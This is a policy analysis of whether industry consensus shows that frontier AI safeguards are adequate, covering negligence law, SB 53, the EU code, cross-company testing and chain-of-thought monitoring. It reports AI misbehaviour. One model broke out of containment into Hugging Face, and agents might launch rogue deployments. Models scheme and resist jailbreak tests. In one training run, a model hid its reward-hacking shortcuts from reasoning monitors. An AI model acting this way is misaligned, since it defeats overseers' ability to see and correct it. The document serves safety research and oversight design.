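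Hemel also concedes that custom may be more reliable in an industry with one or a few firms. In his example, an owner with three tugs would save 3 on average by spending 2, so would do the research alone. Frontier developers are few and very large, so they may well find out which precautions are worth taking for their own customers. But Hemel adds that a few dominant firms may face too little competition for custom to reflect what customers want.

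### Customers and strangers in AI

The same distinction leads to different answers for different harms from AI. The weights in this table are suggestions for a reviewer and do not describe current law.

| Harm | Who bears it | Can they bargain with the developer? | Reasonable weight for common practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a large company's files | The customer | Yes, and the customer can compare products and switch | A presumption that the safeguard is good enough |
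| A chatbot gives one of its users dangerous medical advice | The customer | Hardly, since users can't see error rates or negotiate terms | One piece of evidence |
| A criminal uses a model to defraud a pensioner | A stranger | No | Weak evidence, unless the developers can show how often it happens |
| A model helps someone to build a biological weapon | Strangers, possibly in great numbers | No | A floor only |

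Common practice is weaker evidence of adequate safety for AI misuse than for the drifting barge. The boat owners in Chicago were strangers to the barge company, but the company's customers had no wish to see boats damaged. An AI developer's customers include people who want to misuse its models and would prefer weaker safeguards. Honest customers may prefer them too, if a stronger filter would block more of their harmless requests.

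Accidents can also harm strangers. When OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests and could not have negotiated over how well the model was contained. Even if other developers contained their own models in the same way, that would have been poor evidence that the containment was good enough to protect other companies.

Lawsuits by strangers could in principle give developers the right incentives, but only for harms they can afford to pay for. Suppose a developer has assets of $200 billion and a catastrophic attack using its model would cost $2 trillion. The developer could pay at most 10% of the harm. If the victims had a one in five chance of tracing the attack to the model and winning in court, the developer would expect to pay 2%. A developer guided only by money would then spend at most $2 to prevent $100 of expected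 harm, and so would its competitors.

Some developers surely care about strangers for other reasons, including conscience and fear of regulation, and those motives can produce better safeguards than the calculation predicts. But they may not be strong enough to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, so a reviewer would still need direct evidence.

Common practice is still useful as a minimum standard, even for the worst risks. If four developers use the same method to protect their models against theft and a fifth does not, the fifth should have to explain why. It might have a good reason, such as a test showing that its own method works better.

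### California's "industry-consensus best practices"

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies its main duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not define "industry-consensus best practices", and it requires developers to describe their approach to these practices, not to adopt them. Under a literal reading, a developer could comply by explaining which common practices it considered and why it rejected them.

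Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, and the law encourages but does not require them to make disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices". The legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks a best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public, so it made reporting compulsory.

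A developer could cite its rivals' practices to support a claim that it had described the industry's consensus accurately. It could not use them to show that its safeguards were adequate, because SB 53 sets no acceptable level of risk. The law does hold each developer to its own framework, so a developer cannot excuse skipping a test it promised to run by showing that its rivals skip it too.

Someone harmed by a model could still sue for negligence, and the developer might then argue that the state had endorsed the industry's consensus. The tug case suggests that a court might not find this decisive. A federal law required radios on some ships but not on tugs like these, and it was meant to let ships call for help, not receive forecasts. Neither judge thought the law settled what a careful tug owner should carry. SB 53 likewise leaves open much of what counts as reasonable care, though its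 findings refer to developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

### "State of the art" in Europe

Developers can choose to follow the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues distinguish best practice from state of the art, terms that people often use interchangeably. Best practice is what the providers of the most capable models accept as the methods that "best assess and mitigate systemic risks at any given point in time", where systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to such models. State of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

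A developer could cite its rivals as proof that something is best practice, since the definition depends on what providers accept. But what rivals do is only indirect evidence of what they accept as best. Five developers might all agree that outside testing is the best method but skip it because it is slow.

Rivals' practice is much weaker evidence that a method is state of the art. A university laboratory might publish a better test that no company uses, and the test could still be at the forefront of research. Taken literally, the definition even has the odd consequence that once every provider accepts a leading method as the best, it becomes best practice and something else has to be the state of the art.

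The code expects developers to use "at least the state of the art" in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Its definition of an "appropriate" measure is looser and allows best practice where suitable and necessary for the purpose. A developer that relies on either must keep a justification for its choice and give it to the European AI Office on request. The fact that competitors do the same might explain the choice, but it would be a poor justification unless the developer also showed that the method works.

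Some of the code's requirements barely depend on what rival companies do. For example, developers testing what a model can do must be as skilled at drawing out its abilities as the people who might misuse it. If every company tested less thoroughly than a capable attacker would, they would all fail to meet this requirement.

The code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. If following the whole code does not prove compliance, showing that other companies use the same method certainly should not. But developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk and have to justify them. If they all choose similar criteria, a regulator may find it hard not to treat the common choice as the acceptable level.

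The code does give weight to existing practice in one place. A developer can skip outside testing for a new model if it is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". A model can qualify as the reference because it was on the market before the code appeared, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This works like a presumption in favor of older models. Developers will rarely know enough about a rival's model to use it as a reference, unless the rival has published nearly everything about it. Still, a reviewer should check whether anyone tested the reference model properly or it qualified mainly because it came out before the code.

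### What a federal law could change

The US Congress is also considering bills on frontier AI. Their effect on claims about common practice will depend on a few details of the wording.

A bill that made compliance with industry standards a complete defence would let a developer win a case by showing that it did what its rivals do, even where strangers bear the harm. A bill that only required more disclosure would leave such claims roughly where SB 53 does, though it might produce better evidence for judging them. The largest change would come from a law that set an acceptable level of risk and let a regulator block models that exceeded it. Developers would then have to show that their safeguards met that level, and their rivals' practice would be at most one piece of evidence.

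Even a regulator with that power could end up relying on common practice. If it approved one developer's safeguard and then approved others because they resembled the first, all the approvals would depend on a single judgment. Unless the federal law displaced state negligence law, a court could still find after an accident that the whole industry had lagged.

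## Obtain agreement that is better evidence

If the firms' present agreement is weak evidence, a reviewer can ask them for agreement that would be stronger evidence. A regulator with legal powers could require most of the steps below. An auditor could make them a condition of approving a safeguard, and other reviewers can at least find out which steps a firm refuses.

### Collect estimates before the firms compare them

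The reviewer sends every firm the same question on the same day and asks the people who tested the safeguard to answer in writing. The reviewer should ask for a number, such as the share of skilled attempts that would get past a filter, with a range and the evidence behind it. Once all the answers have arrived, the reviewer shares them with all the firms and asks for a second estimate. This might take each firm a few days.

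Experiments have had mixed results on whether people do better after seeing each other's estimates. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in groups of 12, answered each question five times, and earned money for answers close to the truth. When they could see the group's estimates between rounds, their answers moved closer together, but the groups did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, and the students became more confident.

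*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports a larger experiment with 1,360 people, which Becker and colleagues first published in 2017. Some participants worked in networks of 40 in which everyone had the same number of connections. After seeing their neighbours' average estimate twice, they gave answers that were 43% less spread out, but the error of the group's average fell by 10%. People who started close to the truth changed their answers less, so they pulled the others towards it. In centralised networks, where one person had far more connections than anyone else, the group moved towards that person's opinion whether or not it was right. Becker also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement.

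A simple identity explains part of the disagreement. If n people give estimates x₁ to xₙ of a true value θ, and c is their average, then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-c)^2$$

The squared error of a group's average estimate equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three firms estimate that 2%, 4% and 9% of attacks get past a filter, and the truth is 4%. Their average is 5%. If they then talk and all settle on 5%, the members' average squared error falls from 9.7 to 1, but the group's average is no more accurate. A reviewer who saw only the final estimates would see three firms agreeing on a wrong number. The initial estimates would have shown how uncertain the firms were, so the reviewer should keep and publish both sets.

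Answers to yes-or-no questions are worse evidence than numerical estimates. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, found that when people exchange opinions before a vote, the majority usually grows, even if it is wrong. In their example, a team must decide whether to build a piece of software or buy it for $100,000, when building it would cost less. Discussion lowers the team's average estimate of the building cost from $132,500 to $120,000, which is closer to the truth, but raises the share voting to buy from 60% to 80%. Judging whether a safeguard is adequate also means comparing an estimate with a threshold, so the reviewer should ask the firms only for the estimate and make the comparison without taking a vote.

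Frontier developers resemble the centralised networks more than the decentralised ones. Anthropic's policy and METR's advice shaped many of the other frameworks, and developers usually publish only a verdict on a safeguard. They do have the advantage that they can also read a rival's reasons and test results, whereas the people in these experiments saw only numbers. But the experimenters paid people to be accurate, while developers profit from a reassuring answer. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* suggests that such an incentive could make exchange more harmful. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* adds that crowds can converge on a very poor answer when they repeatedly share and update their opinions.

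A central influence can still help. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. In these experiments, centralised groups tended to do better when a few first estimates were extreme, because those estimates pull a simple average far from the truth. Estimates of rare disasters may well include such extremes. The reviewer can handle them more easily by using the median. When Lorenz and colleagues asked for Switzerland's population density, the first answers had an average of 2,644 people per square kilometre and a median of 130, much closer to the true figure of 184.

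Sealing estimates can't undo earlier influence, and a company's lawyers may rewrite what its testers submit. If sealing reduced the probability of a shared cause from 20% to 10% in the earlier example, the probability that the safeguard is adequate after five endorsements would rise from 58% to 71%.

### Have competitors test each other's safeguards

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results in August. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* lists sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), self-preservation and help with misuse among the problems they looked for. Anthropic found o3 the most robust of the OpenAI models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini more often cooperated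 with misuse. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas and compared them with its own models:

| What OpenAI tested | What it found |
|---|---|
| Whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | Claude did about as well as o3 or slightly better |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training | Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini, though in one scenario it matched o3 after OpenAI allowed for errors by the automatic grader |
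| Making up facts | Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made up more |
| Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates; Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning turned on |

Each company therefore published weaknesses in a competitor's models, and OpenAI published some of its own. That is better evidence than two companies endorsing themselves. But the exercise left out much of what a reviewer would need to judge a safeguard. Both companies relaxed some of the protections outside the models so that the tests could run, so the results mostly concern the models' training and not the complete set of safeguards a user would face. OpenAI also did not try to estimate how likely real-world harm was or to compare the companies exactly. In one set of tests, it replayed conversations its testers had developed to exploit its own models. Claude did well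 on them, but it may have had other weaknesses that those conversations could not reveal.

OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic had found generally matched its own research priorities, and took this as support for them. The match could also mean that both companies look for problems in the same places.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a safeguard and another finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. Since the second team found half of the first team's flaws, it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 30. The two teams found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for everyone to find. If the teams use nearly the same tests, they will find nearly the same flaws and may wrongly conclude that almost none are left.

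Two companies that test each other may also go easy on each other, because each knows what the other could publish. A reviewer could instead arrange for company A to test B, B to test C, and C to test A, with the results sent straight to the reviewer. OpenAI found Anthropic's models straightforward to test, so the main obstacle would probably be access, since a developer has good commercial reasons not to show a rival an unreleased model.

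### Use outside assessors who are free to publish

An assessor that does not sell AI models can often see more than a competitor can. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used the models internally. METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and records of past incidents to study whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

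METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

This assessment is much more useful to a reviewer than four companies each reporting that their agents are under control, because one assessor asked the same question about all four and the answer was partly unfavorable. METR also notes that it could repeat such an assessment at regular intervals, whereas most risk assessments cover a single model at its release. Some of the evidence still came from the companies, including their statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' written reasoning to look legible.

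Assessors can also test safeguards from inside a company. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring by a METR staff member, and another at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies, though METR judged that current models would find it very hard to defeat Anthropic's monitors. Such a test takes three to six weeks of one person's work, which is a small expense for a large developer.

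When every developer uses the same assessor, the assessor becomes a shared cause of their agreement. METR lists seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's work and three of OpenAI's between October 2025 and early November 2026. METR also helped propose the safety frameworks and, according to METR's *Careers*, contributed to standards for evaluating models. If METR has overlooked a kind of failure, that failure may be missing from all its templates, tests and reviews.

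Suppose an assessor approves 90% of adequate safeguards and 10% of inadequate ones, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 9. If it uses the same method to approve the same safeguard at four developers, the ratio may still be close to 9. Approval from a second, equally accurate assessor whose errors are unrelated to the first's would raise the ratio to 81. A reviewer should therefore prefer adding a second assessor with a different method to having the first visit more companies.

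An assessor can also lose its access. METR can't compel companies to cooperate, and *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* says that its role as an auditor depends partly on their willingness to grant access. METR is funded by donations and discloses conflicts of interest that it can't avoid, but companies also give it free use of their models. A company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. A regulator could reduce this risk by guaranteeing access by law and choosing the assessor itself. Where no regulator does this, the reviewer should read the contract to see who can delay or change a report, and ask the assessor what it wanted to see but couldn't.

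### Ask for predictions, objections and reluctant endorsements

A firm's claim that its safeguard is "robust" is too vague for a test to contradict. The reviewer can instead ask the firm to predict, before an outside team tries to defeat the safeguard, how many of the team's attempts will succeed.

The prediction has to be one that would probably fail if the safeguard were inadequate. In the example at the beginning, a government allowed one success in 10,000 serious attempts, and the filter let through one in 500. Suppose a firm predicts that none of 1,000 independent attempts will succeed. The prediction would come true 90% of the time if the filter just met the limit, but only 14% of the time if it let through one in 500. A correct prediction would have a likelihood ratio of 6.7, higher than the maximum of 5 for endorsements in the earlier example.

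Making predictions takes almost no effort, but testing them takes more. Firms may choose easy predictions, so the reviewer should write the questions. It also helps to record how many of each firm's predictions turn out to be right. If a firm is 95% sure of each of ten unrelated predictions and three turn out to be wrong, it was either very unlucky (about a 1% chance) or overconfident.

The reviewer should also ask for the best case against the safeguard, written by someone who helped to test it and published with the firm's own conclusion. Requiring this lets testers object without seeming disloyal. The objection can become a formality, and a firm may even deliberately include a weak one, because a dissenter can make the others' agreement more credible. The reviewer can check by asking outside experts whether they know of a stronger objection.

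An endorsement is the strongest evidence when it comes from someone reluctant to give it. Suppose a critic of the industry would endorse an adequate safeguard 30% of the time and an inadequate one only 2% of the time. The critic's endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 15, compared with 2.25 for a firm's endorsement in the earlier example. The critic's refusal has a ratio of about 0.7, so it is only weak evidence against the safeguard.

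A critic's favorable judgment is better evidence of adequacy when it addresses a particular safeguard and risk than when it only compares companies. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, ranks Anthropic first overall. It ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a variety of external testers. Both rankings are favorable judgments from a critical source, but a company can rank first without being safe enough. A reviewer would need to ask the institute whether a particular safeguard keeps a particular risk below the acceptable level.

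An insurer's price can be evidence too, as it was for the anaesthetists. If an insurer charges $2 million a year to cover a loss of $1 billion and does not expect to lose money, it must estimate the yearly probability of that loss at below 0.2%. The reviewer should read the exclusions first, because the price of a policy that does not cover mass-casualty attacks is no evidence of their probability. An insurer that relies on the developer's own test results has not made a separate judgment.

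People exposed to the harm often can't evaluate a filter, but they can say whether they accept the level of risk it is supposed to meet. A regulator could ask companies in Hugging Face's position what evidence would satisfy them that models are contained during testing. If some object to any risk, someone with public authority has to decide.

### Let some firms use different methods

When all firms use the same safeguard, nobody can compare it with an alternative, as happened with the pulse oximeter. A regulator could let firms choose between two or more methods and then compare the results. For common misuse, the comparison would not take long. Suppose one filter lets through one attempt in 1,000 and another lets through two. A study would need about 23,500 attempts on each filter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take a little over three weeks if each filter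 received 1,000 attempts a day.

But different firms have different users and models, which could explain a difference in results. In a fairer test, one firm would randomly assign its traffic to the two filters, provided both meet a minimum standard. For catastrophic misuse, the firms would have to compare the filters in stress tests.

Variety can also show where a safeguard is unclear. Anthropic describes a study that generated over 300,000 scenarios in which a model has to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and the exercise helped the researchers find contradictions and ambiguities in one developer's written rules for its models. If all the models had responded alike, the researchers might not have known which rules to examine.

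The best argument for uniform safeguards is that attackers can choose which model to attack. Suppose an attacker has a method that any given filter stops 90% of the time. The chance that five developers all stop it is 59% if their filters are unrelated and 90% if they use the same filter. Uniform standards also make firms' results easier to compare, and a repair at one firm can quickly reach the others. After its exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI wanted more standardised testing tools because they would make the next exercise easier to run.

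But if developers all use the same filter, an attack that gets past it once works everywhere. Developers get more protection from combining different safeguards within each product than from each using a different one. If two unrelated safeguards each stop an attack 90% of the time, an attack that has to get past both succeeds only 1% of the time, and every developer can use the same pair.

A regulator could reasonably require every developer to meet the same minimum level of protection and undergo the same core tests, while leaving them free to exceed that minimum in different ways. It should also keep some tests that vary between developers and from year to year. Otherwise developers may build safeguards that pass the common tests but provide little other protection.

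### Competition law and secrecy

Competitors that exchange safety information risk breaking competition law, as the carmakers' cases showed. The risk is greatest if they discuss prices or release dates, or agree not to exceed a standard. Sending separate answers to a reviewer is usually safer than meeting to compare them, and keeps the judgments more independent. The second round of estimates needs more care because it shows each firm what the others think. The reviewer could remove names and commercial details, and ask the competition authority for guidance first.

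Secrecy is harder to deal with, because a full account of how a safeguard fails could help someone defeat it. The reviewer can publish the number and kind of tests, who ran them, the overall results and a description of what is missing. The reviewer can then let a few cleared experts check the rest, but everyone else has to trust those experts.

Confidentiality can also stop an assessor from using what it learns at one company when it assesses another. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it. This protects the companies, but a team working at one developer might not hear that colleagues found the same weakness at another. A contract could allow the assessor to share the general type of weakness without naming the company.

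An assessor that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. A regulator that relies on outside assessors should budget for protecting them.

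## Two frontier AI safeguards judged step by step

Leading AI developers largely agree that a model needs stronger safeguards once it could help an amateur build a biological weapon. Several are also wary of penalising a model for what it writes while it reasons, because a penalty might only teach it to hide misbehaviour. Someone could cite either practice as a sign that a danger is under control, so both are worth putting through all the checks.

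The numbers below are illustrative guesses that seem defensible from public information. A reviewer who can question the developers should replace them. Every claim starts with a 30% chance of being true, as in the earlier examples, so any difference in the results comes from the evidence.

### Where the biological threshold lies

In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, described an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's biological abilities call for more caution. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six use some version of the same threshold, which a model reaches if it would significantly help people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources available to them.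 METR found similar thresholds at G42 and Magic, but no capability thresholds at Cohere, Naver or NVIDIA.

The six developers word their thresholds differently enough that they could disagree about whether a particular model has crossed them. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers must judge for themselves what counts as "significant" help. It also leaves open which baseline to use and how much evidence would show that a model has crossed the threshold. It reports full consensus only on the importance of measuring how much a model helps unskilled people. The Forum does not specify which safeguards would be enough once a model crosses the threshold, so a developer can cite its brief for where the threshold should lie, but not to show that its own safeguards are adequate.

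A threshold is well placed if it triggers stronger safeguards before the risk exceeds an acceptable level. Suppose, as before, that a developer judging independently would endorse a well-placed threshold with probability 0.9 and a badly placed one with probability 0.4. If the probability of a shared cause is 20%, six endorsements are 3.1 times as likely for a well-placed threshold as for a badly placed one. If it is 80%, they are only 1.1 times as likely.

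The higher probability is easy to defend. The Forum's evidence of a consensus consists mainly of the six companies' own frameworks, which drew on the same template and advice. The Forum also held discussions with people from universities, industry and government, and it cites three outside publications that discuss similar ideas. The academics' and officials' views could have been the most valuable evidence, because they had no models to sell. But the brief does not name them or report whether any of them disagreed, so a reviewer can't count their opinions as separate judgments.

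Endorsing the threshold places very little burden on a developer, since the developer decides for itself what is "significant". Acting on it is more burdensome, because filters block some harmless requests and protecting a model against theft takes money and staff. In 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4, OpenAI to ChatGPT Agent and the reasoning version of GPT-5, and Google DeepMind to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. None of the three had definitive evidence that its model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic could not rule it out, OpenAI described its decision as precautionary, and Google DeepMind's model had set off an early-warning alert. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) also describes added safeguards, but they cover the general category of abuse that might cause serious injury or damage.

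A developer that acts before it is sure a model has crossed a threshold is in effect using a lower threshold, so its safeguards are more likely to be in place in time. If a well-placed threshold would make the three developers' decisions up to twice as likely, the range for the ratio becomes 1.1 to 6. Their decisions count as one piece of evidence here because they relied on similar kinds of tests and the later developers could see what the earlier ones had done.

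Controlled trials provide more direct evidence. Researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. Early trials found little or no benefit from AI, but they tested models that are now outdated and had few participants, who may not have been typical. In a trial Anthropic published in 2025, models without safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks that stand in for part of the process. The Forum has helped fund another trial with novices.

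These trials support having a threshold for help to novices, though legal limits keep researchers from making the trials very realistic. Anthropic's trial is not evidence that the safeguards work, because it used models without them.

### Whether the biological safeguards suffice

The three developers chose broadly similar protections, including filters on what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4, which also include exemptions for trusted users, deliberate attacks by testers, payments to outsiders who find flaws, and measures against theft of the model.

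The companies agree on these methods but have not yet agreed that they are adequate. According to the text METR reprints, OpenAI's framework forbids releasing a model above its "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. By releasing GPT-5, OpenAI therefore implied that it had done so. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet that standard, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. It also warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment and mitigation.

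Without a number for "sufficiently" or "significantly", an outsider can't tell whether either company has failed. The reviewer has to supply an acceptable level, such as the opening example's limit of one success in 10,000 serious attempts.

All three companies had finished models they wanted to sell, similar filters to choose from, and no binding limit to meet. If there was a 50% to 90% chance that these influences would have led all three to release their models with inadequate safeguards, the same endorsement rates as before give the three releases a ratio between 1.1 and 1.6.

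The developers have kept these safeguards since, which adds a little evidence that they are adequate, because testers and paid outsiders look for flaws. If this search gave the developers a 5% to 40% chance of finding and replacing inadequate safeguards by now, the safeguards' continued use has a likelihood ratio between 1.05 and 1.7. Multiplying this range by the earlier range of ratios gives 1.1 to 2.7.

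Outside research gives some reason for doubt. Safeguards have improved, but researchers have still got past filters, and many protections have never been thoroughly tested. Users can also remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, so even excellent filters at three companies would not keep the total risk low if anyone could download an equally capable model. Because a failure would mostly harm third parties, common practice should be only a minimum.

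Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) helpfully separates the two questions. One part assesses whether the model has reached a threshold for these weapons, and includes testing by outsiders. Another part covers how well the safeguards resist attack. A reviewer who wants to know whether the safeguards suffice should start with the results in the second part, and check who designed the tests and what would have counted as a failure.

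Overall, the developers' agreement has a likelihood ratio between about 1.1 and 6 for the claim that the threshold is well placed, and between about 1.1 and 2.7 for the claim that the safeguards are adequate. The second range would change most if the same outside team attacked each developer's complete set of safeguards and reported how many serious attempts succeeded. As calculated earlier, if 1,000 independent attempts all failed, the ratio would be 6.7 in favor of a filter that just meets the limit over one that lets through one attempt in 500. Two successes would be about 60 times as probable with the weaker filter. One test could therefore be stronger evidence, for or against the safeguards, than the developers' agreement.

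### Why developers leave the reasoning alone

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Developers train it mostly by rewarding good final answers. When a model cheats on a task, it often writes that it is about to, with phrases such as "Let's hack", so a second program can read the reasoning and flag the cheating. If a developer penalised the model for writing such phrases, the model might keep cheating without writing them, and the second program would miss it.

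In July 2025, 41 researchers argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that readable reasoning is a valuable and fragile opportunity for safety. Twenty-five of them worked at six AI developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta and OpenAI. Most of the others worked for the British government's AI Security Institute, universities or independent research groups.

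They give two reasons why the text a model writes while reasoning might reveal what it is doing. First, nearly all frontier models use the transformer design, which can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it writes something down. So on hard enough tasks, the model has to use its own text as working memory. Second, on easier tasks a model may still tend to write out its reasoning, though further training could remove that tendency.

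In the statement, Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well others can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results, and take them into account when they train and release models. They do not propose a rule against training on the reasoning. They warn that rewarding or penalising it directly could make it a less faithful record, but add that this might also teach models to reason more safely, and that a large gain of that kind could justify a small loss in readability. Korbak and colleagues signed as individuals, so the statement does not commit their employers to anything.

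A reviewer should therefore judge two claims separately: that penalising the reasoning hides misbehaviour without removing it, and the much broader claim that reading the reasoning is an adequate safeguard. The experiments are better evidence than the 41 signatures, which add little to either claim. The signatories agreed on one text together, so their signatures are closer to one joint judgment than to 41 separate ones.

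### An accidental experiment at Google

Korbak and colleagues cite earlier OpenAI experiments which suggested that direct pressure on the reasoning can make it less faithful. Google later obtained a similar result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company unintentionally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without properly doing the task) to the model's written reasoning.

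Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details from Google's safety report about a small training run that was not part of any model Google released. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the model used words associated with them, fell by 61%. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

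If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. The number it mentioned would have fallen by only about 10%, so the model probably also wrote less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model had greatly improved, when it had become somewhat worse.

If the penalty had taught the model to stop taking shortcuts, signs of shortcuts in its solutions would have become rarer, along with mentions of them in its reasoning. In a comparable Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This makes it less likely that something else about the training caused the drop in mentions.

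Google and OpenAI ran their experiments separately, but their researchers know each other's work. Anca Dragan, for example, signed the joint statement and co-wrote Google's account of the accident. It is reassuring that nobody designed Google's run to confirm the idea, but the people who analysed it would have known what to look for, and they might have been less likely to publish a run in which a penalty had worked well.

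The companies' interests matter less here than in the biological case. Google had to admit a mistake, though the result supported its existing policy of not penalising the reasoning. Not penalising it saves a developer some work but also leaves embarrassing text in place, and Korbak and colleagues expect developers who show the reasoning to users to face pressure to make it look safe.

Developers also get quick feedback on the narrow claim. They can compare the model's written reasoning with what it does, and a single training run may be enough to show that the two diverge. This requires a way to detect shortcuts without relying on the reasoning, and that method will miss shortcuts that leave no trace in the solution.

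Suppose an experiment of this kind has an 80% chance of showing that a penalty hides misbehaviour if the narrow claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. Two positive results from independent experiments would then be 16 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If there is a 2% to 20% chance that shared expectations or selective publication would have produced both results whether or not the claim is true, that ratio falls to between 3 and 11.

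The narrow claim does not imply that developers should never train on the reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without penalising bad thoughts or using a monitor. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them because of training against a monitor, and it helped in all three. If other researchers confirm the result, a developer would have good reason to depart from common practice in this way, and a reviewer should not treat leaving the reasoning alone as a strict minimum.

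The ratio for the narrow claim depends most on whether developers have unpublished runs in which a penalty reduced the misbehaviour itself. A reviewer could ask each developer to list every run in which it put pressure on the reasoning, deliberately or not. If the lists contained only the known results, the reviewer could stop worrying about selective publication, and the ratio would be closer to 16. If they included two equally good experiments with the opposite result, the ratio would fall to 1.

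### Whether reading the reasoning is enough

Google's figures also show why the broad claim needs separate evidence. Even at the start of the run, the model left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned. If monitors missed 11.2% of sabotage attempts, and only one attempt in 1,000 could acceptably go unnoticed, other safeguards would have to catch about 99% of what the monitors missed.

A defender could reply that most shortcuts are simple, while serious sabotage would require planning that a model has to write down. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many of the worst risks but call it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They also warn that harmless-looking reasoning can create a false sense of safety. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) makes a related point in its title.

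A developer could follow the practice perfectly and still end up with model reasoning that nobody can rely on. Training a model's answers to look good may also change its reasoning, because the same parts of the model produce both. A developer that uses the reasoning to find and fix flaws in its tests may be left with the kinds of cheating that do not appear in the reasoning. A new design might also let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

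The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which makes deliberate concealment harder. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has much stronger control than other models. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist.

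By November OpenAI was more pessimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well models can reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text before further training could do more reasoning without writing it down, and some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. The paper describes its measures of both abilities as imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

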